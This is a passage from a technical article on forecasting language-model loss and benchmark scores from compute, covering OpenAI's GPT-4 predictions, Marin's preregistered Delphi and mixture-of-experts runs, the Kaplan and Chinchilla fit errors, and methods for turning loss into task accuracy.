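OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for the problems in HumanEval. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates over a group of problems and found that the negative of this average fell roughly as a power law:

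−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

This law has no floor, so every pass rate approaches 100 percent as compute grows. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that the left side is 1.0 for a model trained with a thousandth of the final compute. The left side would then be 0.25 for the full-size model, and the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) would rise from 37 to 78 percent.

The method works only where every model solves every problem at least some of the time, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI restricted the fit to such problems and models, setting aside the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval and sorting the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The fitted models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began. The forecast was very accurate for the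 third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, which it missed. A developer looking for new abilities would be most interested in the 15 problems that the fit left out.

OpenAI had an advantage over outside forecasters because it knew the compute and had models trained by the same recipe. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* reviews an outside forecast that estimated GPT-4's loss before its release and used the estimate to predict a score of 79.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI reported 86.4 percent. The previous record was 75.2 percent, so the forecast predicted a new record but less than half of the improvement.

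A smooth curve can be a poor guide to performance on a single task, as Hindsight Neglect shows. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, a game offers a 91 percent chance of losing $900 and a 9 percent chance of earning $5. The expected result is a loss of about $819, so playing is a bad decision even for someone who wins. The prompt includes solved examples in which good bets paid off and bad ones did not, so a model can answer these correctly by looking only at the outcome. That shortcut fails on the test questions, where outcome and expected value disagree. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² FLOP of training compute. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed it.

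OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Marin's Delphi suite

Marin registers its forecasts in public. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. Marin's *About Delphi* describes the three parts of Delphi, the project's first scaling suite: a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, a set of models trained by that recipe with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones. Some of the models are deliberately unbalanced because the set includes IsoFLOP sweeps. One of these, documented in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens,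 about one token per parameter.

The recipe uses a version of the Adam optimizer that holds the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value. This removes the need for weight decay, which normally keeps weights from growing too large and would otherwise have to be tuned. The recipe also sets the learning rate by rule. Part of this rule lowers the rate for longer runs, in proportion to (2.5 billion/D)^0.3. For the largest Delphi run, this correction alone cuts the rate to about a fifth of its reference value.

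The largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens, using 10²³ FLOP. Marin fitted its scaling law to runs that used at most about a three-hundredth of that compute and registered a forecast of the final loss. The actual loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast. If Delphi's loss, floor and exponent resembled those in the worked example, an error of 0.2 percent would equal the effect of changing the compute by about 8 percent.

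Marin's error was small compared with the range of plausible forecasts. If the loss starts at 2.5 and has a floor of 1.9, a 300-fold increase in compute lowers it to 2.24 with an exponent of 0.1 and to 2.15 with an exponent of 0.154. These forecasts differ by 4 percent, twenty times Marin's error. The forecast was therefore accurate enough to distinguish between two exponents that researchers could reasonably have chosen, provided they agreed on the floor.

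Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It used compute to predict a soft metric, such as the probability of the right answer, and then converted that metric into a score using results from other groups' models. The 0.2 percent figure applies only to the loss, and the conversion adds its own errors.

The accuracy of the forecast also depends on how large the small runs are. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers midtraining, a further stage of training on a different mix of text, and lets readers choose how many of the smaller runs to include in the fit. Predictions for the held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse when a reader drops the largest of the small runs, and the fit breaks down when the reader drops the next largest ones too. The page also uses the first part of a run to predict how the same run will end, which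 helps with stopping a bad run early but not with deciding whether to start one.

### A forecast that the run beat

Marin's next large run used a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for each token. The 6ND rule counts only active parameters for such models, so a trillion training tokens works out to about 10²³ FLOP, the same as the largest Delphi run.

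Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before launching the run. In May, Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the final loss was lower. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was within 1 percent of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

A loss below the forecast means a better model than expected, but it is still a forecasting error. With the values in the worked example, a loss 1 percent below the forecast is what the forecast would have predicted for a run with up to 1.5 times the compute. The error could have occurred because the fitted floor was too high, the small runs were less well tuned than the large one, or the team chose a cautious number. A single run can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does make it less likely that the new design would lose its advantage at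 a size the team had not yet tried.

The forecast was accurate enough for this decision. Hall reports that the mixture-of-experts recipe was 6.7 times faster than the dense Delphi recipe in theory and 3.6 times faster in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. Even an error of a factor of 1.5 is small compared with those gains, but it would matter much more to a team choosing between two designs that differ by 20 or 30 percent.

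Marin has since trained two larger-budget models, Snowball and the 535-billion-parameter model that Dial describes.

| Run | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 628 billion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 0.2 percent |
| First large mixture of experts | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Lower, within 1 percent |
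| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1 percent |
| 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (from 6ND) | On track early in the run |

Losses from different runs aren't always comparable. Dial notes that Snowball's training mix contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text, so its loss is lower than the 129-billion-parameter model's for reasons unrelated to quality. A loss forecast therefore has to specify the text being predicted as well as the compute.

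The newest forecast is harder to interpret because the team changed the training setup during the run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) predicts the model's result on Paloma, a standard test set for language models, from runs 300 times smaller. It calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team expected to keep improving the model during training. In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that the model was matching the predictions. The run finished on 5 November, more than three weeks early. By then the team had twice changed the mix of training text and had extended the length of text the model handles at once from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000.

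These changes to the recipe make the forecast a weaker test of the scaling law. If the finished model beats the forecast, part of the difference may come from the improvements and part from an error in the law. Separating the two would require another run with the original recipe. A result worse than the forecast would be easier to interpret, since the changes were supposed to help.

Marin's earlier forecasts also influenced the design of the 535-billion-parameter model. Both earlier mixture-of-experts runs had finished without sudden jumps in loss, and Dial writes that this evidence of stability would not have applied to a very different design. Such a design needed a larger expected advantage to be worth the risk. This policy makes sense for a team with one attempt and a fixed deadline, but it favors designs that resemble earlier ones.

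### Why register a forecast in advance

A researcher who already knows the final loss can produce a curve that passes close to it by varying choices such as the formula, the smallest run to include, whether to fit a floor, and which failed runs to leave out. If there are twenty reasonable versions of a fit, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of landing within 0.2 percent of the final loss by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. This can happen without dishonesty, since a version that matches the result naturally looks like the correct one.

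Holding back the largest runs from the fit, as Videau and colleagues did, removes part of this problem. But the researchers already have the held-out results, so they can revise a method after seeing it fail. Registering a forecast fixes the method before the result exists.

Public registration also makes failures visible. A laboratory that publishes only its successful forecasts will look accurate even if half of its forecasts fail. OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions in advance, but readers learned of them from the same report that gave the results. Marin posted its forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run on GitHub and let anyone follow the run live, so the team could not quietly drop the forecast if the run went badly.

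A team that registers a forecast can still set an easy target, perhaps to beat its own forecast, or choose a conservative design that is easy to predict. Dial acknowledges part of this, writing that a registered forecast means something only if the team works to make it accurate and trusts the architecture to scale predictably. It would help to register an expected range along with the single number, so that outsiders could check over many runs whether results fall inside the range as often as they should. Four runs by one team, three of them at about the same compute, are too few for that check.

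A registered forecast is also useful during the run, because a loss that drifts from the predicted path gives the team a reason to look for a fault before it has spent the whole budget. Dial describes faults that Marin found while testing in the month before launch. In about one run in ten, a numerical error made the size of the model's output layer collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. One way of training the embedding table seemed fine at first, but raising its learning rate by 20 percent produced growing spikes in the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. The largest spike was about 60 times the typical value, up from about 6 times at the original rate. A curve fitted to runs without such faults forecasts the loss of a large run that also avoids them.

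## How extrapolated loss curves go wrong

Marin's registered forecasts came within 1 percent of the final loss. The best-known scaling forecast to go wrong was also based on curves that fit their data closely, and it influenced how developers divided their compute for about two years.

### Kaplan's advice and its correction

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. In their fit, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 exponents of 0.49 and 0.51 instead give a model 3.1 times larger and 3.2 times as many tokens. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of 24 under Kaplan's rule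 and stays almost unchanged under Hoffmann's.

Later studies looked for the cause in the small runs. Li and colleagues describe two, one by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song and one by Tomer Porian and others, that both trace much of the problem to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave out the embedding table when counting parameters. The table makes up a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. In Li and colleagues' own scaling ladder, the smallest model has about 12 million parameters without the table and 35 million with it, while the largest has 1.0 billion without it and 1.1 billion with it. Leaving out the table would make the ladder appear to span a factor of 83 in size instead of 32, so the best model size would seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

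Porian and others also blamed the warmup, the start of a run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. A warmup of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run. At a small compute budget, the largest models train on the fewest tokens, so a long warmup hurts them most and makes the best model size come out too small. This effect fades at larger budgets, so the best size again seems to grow too fast with compute. By changing the warmup, the way the learning rate falls, the parameter count and a few other settings, Porian and others could reproduce either paper's result, although they fitted their laws to only 16 training runs.

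Li and colleagues tested some of these explanations on two sets of runs. Leaving the embedding table out of the compute count barely changed the fit on either set. Leaving it out of the parameter count, N, substantially changed the law for Porian and colleagues' models, and the difference grew with scale. When Li and colleagues fitted Kaplan's formula to the newer runs, the optimal training set repeatedly came out as one data point. They suspect that part of the trouble is that Kaplan and colleagues reported so little about their procedure.

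The range of model sizes and token-to-parameter ratios in the runs also affects the fit. When Li and colleagues dropped every model above about 100 million parameters, the predicted optimal number of tokens per parameter changed a lot. Fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter predicted an optimum below 18 for large budgets, while fits to runs with at least 22 predicted one above 22. A developer who assumes roughly where the optimum lies and trains only on one side of it will therefore tend to confirm the assumption.

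### An error in the corrected fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' result was also flawed. Their fit of the whole loss surface recommended far more tokens per parameter than their other two methods, and *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, explains why. DeepMind had not released the losses, so the group recovered them from a published figure, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its color, to an accuracy of about 0.01 nats. The group recovered 245 runs and excluded five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

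The replication found two mistakes in Hoffmann's paper. The paper rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The more precise value appears in comments in the paper's source file. The second mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

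The table shows the recommendation that follows from each set of constants at Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The last two columns are calculated from the constants.

| Constants | E | α | β | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, rounded | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 72 billion | 18 |

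The refit agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with the model they built, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. By the refitted constants, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens, instead of following Kaplan's advice, would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Stopping early also produced the implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the range by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs, and each refit stopped close to where it started. According to the replication, a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500. The replication's 80 percent range is about fifty times wider.

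After the group corrected the rounding, the errors of the old and new fits looked much alike, so a plot would not have revealed the second mistake. A statistical test still strongly favored the new fit.

### A floor that small runs cannot fix

The two fits differ largely in the irreducible loss, E. Small runs give a poor estimate of E, because a curve's floor depends on how quickly its improvements shrink, and small errors in the losses can hide that rate. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, end at losses of 2.40, 2.20 and 2.05. The second tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.15 nats, three quarters of the 0.20 from the first. If each later increase lowers it by three quarters as much as the one before, the remaining reductions total 0.45 nats and the floor is 1.60.

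If the middle run instead ends at 2.19, perhaps because of a lucky random seed, the second step lowers the loss by only two thirds as much as the first, and the floor rises to 1.77. If the middle run ends at 2.21, the floor falls to 1.20. The forecast for a run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest of the three is 1.85 in the first case and 1.71 in the second, against 1.79 for the original numbers. An error of half a percent in one small run therefore moves the floor by up to 0.4 nats.

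The two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs are a real example of this. The table gives the lowest loss each fit predicts at a given compute, calculated from the unrounded constants and the refit. The sweeps covered 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann, unrounded | Epoch AI's refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.023 | 3.033 | 0.010 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.729 | 2.730 | 0.000 |
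| 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.419 | 2.422 | 0.004 |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 2.201 | 2.219 | 0.018 |
| 3 × 10²² | 2.049 | 2.084 | 0.035 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.868 | 1.934 | 0.067 |

Within the sweeps, the losses predicted by the original constants and the refit never differ by more than 0.02 nats. At an extrapolation factor of 1,000, they differ by 0.067 nats, or about 3.5 percent. If the refit is right, reaching the loss that the original constants predict for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 100 times as much compute.

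Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, call the floor, E, the hardest constant to pin down, because its effect is visible only when the model, the data and the length of training are all large, and those runs are the most expensive. They refitted their own formula to 200 random resamples of the runs recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, and the middle 95 percent of the estimates for E ran from 0.42 to 1.88. Some of that spread comes from their formula having eight constants instead of Chinchilla's five, but even Chinchilla's formula gave a floor that moved by 0.12 when only the fitting program changed.

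### Training outside the fitted regime

The Chinchilla formula describes a model that trains once on plentiful text. Training departs from these conditions when developers run out of new text and train for several epochs, or full passes over the same text. It also does so when they train a small model far past its compute-optimal point, using extra training compute to get a model that takes less compute to run. The formula counts repeated tokens as new, and it always predicts that a larger model will reach a lower loss on the same data.

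A large model with little data can instead overfit, which means that it memorizes its training text and gets worse on new text. Bryant and Liu propose a formula that allows for this. Writing U for the number of unique tokens and keeping D for the number of tokens processed, it is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. It equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it doesn't need to be fitted. The fraction h/(1 + h) stays between 0 and 1, so the loss stays between the floor and L₀, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts an infinite loss as the amount of training data approaches zero. When h is small and the last term is negligible, this formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

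The last term rises with model size and falls with unique data. Given unlimited repetition, the b term vanishes, and the loss is lowest at

N = (α·a·U^δ / (γ·c))^(1/(α+γ))

When the amount of unique training data is fixed, models above a certain size do worse as they get larger, however much compute they get. Bryant and Liu saw this with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. With 60,000 unique training images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters.

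They compared six formulas on nine sets of runs. For each set, they fitted the formulas to the smaller runs and predicted the loss of the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute. The table shows the errors for the five sets of language models, as approximate percentages of the loss. The broken law is a formula whose curve has bends. Farseer is both a set of runs and a nine-constant formula that its makers designed for those runs.

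| Language-model runs | Chinchilla | Broken law, two bends | Farseer | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.3 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Repeated data | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Far past the compute-optimal point | 3.7 | 12.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Kaplan-style learning-rate schedule | 9.8 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Farseer | 2.2 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Loss on repeated data is hard to predict with any formula, and an error of 6 percent is thirty times Marin's on its largest Delphi run. The third row is weak evidence because that set has only 35 runs and the test held out four. Bryant and Liu's formula was also less accurate than another formula in two of their eighteen tests. In one of these, on transformers that learned to write children's stories, its error was 18 percent, compared with 8 percent for an older formula that Niklas Muennighoff and others designed for repeated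 data.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, for as many epochs as helped. The gap in loss between two data budgets grew with model size, which the Chinchilla formula rules out because its size and data terms are separate. The paper's formula, SoftQ, has five constants like Chinchilla's but lets size and data interact, as Skaling does for fresh data. It predicted runs left out of the fit better than Chinchilla's did, and it fitted another group's data better.

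The same study shows how much a curve fitted to repeated data depends on the training recipe. For a 257-million-parameter model with 100 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues got a loss of 3.88 with a common weight decay setting and 3.42 with a much stronger one. That difference of 0.46 nats is much larger than the differences between formulas. Another method, which also trains the model on text with randomly hidden tokens, lowered the loss as much as having 1.3 times the unique data would have. A forecast fitted to the weaker recipe would have underestimated what a fixed stock of text can support.

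Changing the mix of training text also changes the curve. Li and colleagues report that earlier studies found data quality and composition affect both the exponents and the constants, so they advise against combining results from different datasets in one fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a finding that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

Extrapolated loss curves can go wrong partly because test loss is an average over different kinds of text, so it changes with the mix. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on prose and 1.0 on code. Raising the share of code in the test text from 10 to 20 percent lowers the average from 1.9 to 1.8 without any improvement in the model. Under a scaling law with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.1, a run with a loss of 2.5 would need about six times the compute to get the same drop of 0.1.

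Some faults appear only in long or large runs, and formulas for the loss have no term for them. Marin's output-layer collapses, for example, affected about one run in ten and recurred in those runs roughly every 10,000 steps. If the collapses come at random, fifty test runs of 1,000 steps each have only about a 40 percent chance of showing any, while an affected run of 100,000 steps would have about ten. The small runs may therefore fit the curve perfectly even though the large run fails.

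### Bends in the curve

All the formulas so far assume that the trend seen in small runs continues, but some curves bend. A model may make no progress on a task for a while and then improve quickly, or improvement may slow down. In 2022, Ethan Caballero and others proposed a broken neural scaling law, which describes such curves as straight stretches on logarithmic axes joined by smooth bends:

L(C) = E + b·C^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (C/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

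Each bend multiplies the law by another factor with three constants. The constant d sets where the bend occurs, c sets how much the slope changes and f sets how gradual the change is. A law with k bends therefore has 3 + 3k constants to fit.

More constants always allow a closer fit, so a close fit is weak evidence that a curve will predict new points well. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the broken law to models that pick which advertisements to consider at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, typically with six bends and therefore 21 constants. For one family of models, the curve explained 99.6 percent of the variation in the points used to fit it. A curve with 21 constants would probably do about as well on a few dozen points even if it predicted new ones badly. In Bryant and Liu's tests on larger runs, a broken law with two bends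 did worse than the Chinchilla formula on all five sets of language models.

That comparison put broken laws at a disadvantage by merging model size, data and compute into a single input. Caballero and colleagues compared versions that keep the inputs separate, including a plain surface with bends and their unified law, which adds rules about how the pieces combine. One such rule is that each scarce resource sets its own limit on performance. With enough bends, the two can approximate the same set of surfaces, yet the unified law extrapolated best on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks.

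The Chinchilla formula predicted the loss of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs with an error of 1.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for the plain bent surface and 0.4 percent for the unified law. On common-sense questions answered by recurrent models, the plain bent surface's error was about 27 percent, five times the Chinchilla formula's, while the unified law's was 1.2 percent. A flexible formula with the wrong structure can therefore predict worse than a simple one. Bryant and Liu found something similar when they removed a constant from their formula by giving model size and unique data the same exponent in the overfitting term. Its predictions improved for large language models but got worse for their own heavily repeated data.

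Even the right formula cannot predict a bend that does not show in the small runs. Caballero and colleagues studied a task in which a network sees 40 bits and must learn whether an odd number of four particular bits are set, without being told which four. The loss stays flat for the first few hundred training steps and then drops. The unified law predicted the drop, using averages over more than 100 random seeds. Caballero and colleagues then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had trained infinitely many models, and found that the prediction still failed unless some of the fitted points lay close enough to the bend. Forecasting a run 300 times larger than the biggest one in the fit assumes that no new bend begins in between.

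### What the published fits leave out

Readers often cannot check published fits like these. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fit a numerical law, but 15 give no method for counting parameters or compute, and only 17 release their scores or trained models. Most do not report a meaningful test of the law. Those that do mainly check whether the extrapolated curve holds for models a few orders of magnitude larger.

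The group then varied one choice at a time on three sets of runs: those recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, those of Porian and others, and its own ladder. It proposes a four-part checklist for future papers.

| Part of the checklist | Sample questions | What happened in the refits |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Which constants does the law have, and what does it assume about how size and data interact? | Forcing α and β to be equal brought all three sets close to Hoffmann and colleagues' law |
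| Training runs | How many models, at which sizes, on how much data? Does the learning rate change with size? | Using the largest or the smallest model's best learning rate for every size gave very different laws |
| Measurement | Which saved versions of each model count, and on which text? | Including versions saved partway through training often steadied the fit, but not reliably |
| Fitting | Which penalty for errors, which search program, and from which starting values? | Starting values could change the law a great deal, and the choice of penalty mattered less |

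Some of the confusion about Chinchilla comes from the starting values used to fit its scaling law. When Li and colleagues started their search from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, it ended close to those constants, although a wider search found constants that fitted better. So agreement between two fits is weak evidence that they are right if one search started from the other's result.

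They also report that searching for the best learning rate at each size made the fit less stable than using a fixed rate. They suspect the values they tried were too far apart, so each model missed its true optimum by a different amount. Ajroldi and colleagues' method of fitting a smooth curve through the trial settings should reduce this problem, but nobody has settled whether tuning each run is worth the noise it adds.

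### Checks before a large run

The best test of a fit is to hold out the largest runs and predict their loss. Many studies hold out a random sample instead, which mostly tests how well a formula interpolates between the runs it was fitted to. Bryant and Liu found that the best formula for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs depended on the test. The Farseer formula and the older one for repeated data both beat their formula on random samples, but their formula had about half the error of either when they held out the runs with the most compute. Even a test on the largest runs may not extrapolate far enough. The seven extra-large runs that come with the Farseer grid use only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the main grid, while developers want forecasts at hundreds of times as much.

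Fitting several formulas takes very little extra compute once the runs exist. If they agree over the range of the data but disagree at the target scale, the gap between them is a rough lower limit on the uncertainty. Formulas that share an assumption can also share a mistake, so it helps if at least one includes an interaction between model size and data, and at least one allows the loss curve to bend.

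A forecast also needs an interval. The usual method, refitting a formula to resampled runs, makes the interval too narrow because it measures how much the constants vary but misses the error from using the wrong formula. Bryant and Liu use conformal prediction, which builds the interval from past mistakes. They sort the runs by compute, fit the smallest 40 percent and record the errors in predicting the rest. They then move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat until it passes 85 percent. The interval around the new forecast is the range that covers 90 percent of these errors. The method assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, which is reasonable for a run a few times larger but doubtful for one 1,000 times larger.

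A developer can avoid such a long extrapolation by training in stages. Before a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it could train at a hundredth and then a tenth of that compute, refitting the curve after each run so that no forecast extends to more than ten times the compute of the largest finished run. At a hundredth of the compute, the losses predicted by the two sets of Chinchilla constants already differ by 0.035 nats, which is enough for one run to favor one set over the other. The two trial runs use 11 percent as much compute as the final run. If that compute comes out of a fixed budget, the final loss rises by less than 0.003 nats under either set of constants.

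## From predicted loss to predicted task performance

To forecast what a finished model will be able to do, a developer needs both a loss curve and a curve that relates loss or compute to the model's score on a downstream task, meaning a benchmark or practical job used to test the trained model.

Among models trained in similar ways, task scores often improve as loss falls. The runs in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) range from 14 million to 600 million parameters and cover two ways of extending a limited supply of text, repeating it and paraphrasing it. On every task, all the runs fell on a single curve, with results improving steadily as loss fell.

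The shape of that curve differs from task to task, and small models may not reveal it. Take an invented multiple-choice test with four options, so that guessing scores 25 percent, and suppose the score depends on the loss L through an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid):

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10·(L − 2.0)))

| Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.9 | 25.0% |
| 2.5 | 25.5% |
| 2.3 | 28.6% |
| 2.0 | 62.5% |
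| 1.8 | 91.1% |

A scaling ladder with losses between 2.9 and 2.5 would produce scores close to chance, and you could not tell from them that performance starts to improve near a loss of 2.3. An error of 0.02 nats in the loss changes the score by almost 4 points at a loss of 2.0, but by only 0.1 points at 2.5.

### Two steps: compute to loss, then loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, fitted two curves and chained them. One predicts loss from compute and the number of tokens per parameter. The other predicts the average error rate on a set of tasks from the loss:

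Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. The error rate is near ε when the loss is very high, and it drops increasingly fast as the loss falls.

The group trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. It then predicted the largest model's average error over 17 tasks, using runs that together took a twentieth of that model's compute. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are school science questions, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

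| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The average is predictable because the irregularities of individual tasks largely cancel out, but that is little help to a developer who cares about one task. The 0.05 percent error was also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues dropped the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from the second fit, the error rose to 10.64 percent and the extrapolation factor rose from about 24 to about 280. The loss forecast for the same target was still within 0.7 percent without that model, so predicting scores requires larger models in the fit than predicting loss does. The 17 tasks were also the easier ones from a pool of 46, because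 the group kept only those on which a model of about 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by 10 points.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted performance on each task separately. They used a task loss instead of the loss on general text. The task loss is the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The Chinchilla formula predicts this loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, and a sigmoid like the one in the example, with constants fitted to each task, converts it into accuracy.

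Their ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They also tested the models many times during training, which gave them about 1,400 data points for fitting the sigmoid. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1 percent of the two targets' combined compute.

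For both targets, the predicted accuracy was within 2 points of the true accuracy on four tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points, so the average over the other four must have been at least 6. Predicting accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, without predicting the loss first, gave average errors above 30 points.

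A developer can tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten saved versions. Tasks with more variation had larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82. Small tests are also noisy. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent would typically score about 2 points too high or too low by chance.

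The forecasts also apply to a particular test format, in which the group scored each full answer by its probability and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Large models are usually shown all the options and asked to reply with a letter. Models below several billion parameters can't do this reliably, so the ladder gives little basis for forecasting scores in that format.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

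A team at Apple dropped the loss step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescaled each accuracy Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter. The law resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 20 percent, ten times the compute raises the score to 45 percent, and another factor of ten takes it to 67 percent.

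Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times that compute. The law's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 points for a two-step method that converts loss into accuracy with a straight line and 4.7 points for one that uses a sigmoid. They think the two-step methods do worse because errors in the first step grow in the second. The direct law's errors ranged from about half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

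Bhagia and colleagues got 30-point errors from a one-step forecast, but their test was very different. Their targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, whereas the Apple team never went beyond 6.7 times. The Apple team also excluded from its fits any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and reports that the fits become brittle below a compute threshold that varies by task. There is therefore good evidence for using the direct law to forecast the next run up, but not a run a hundred times larger.

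The law also holds only for one mix of training text. When the team trained on web pages alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. The law also describes models straight after pretraining, before they are trained to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities (2026)*, which fits laws to many developers' models at once, notes that this later training can change scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same.

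### Open-ended answers and unfinished runs

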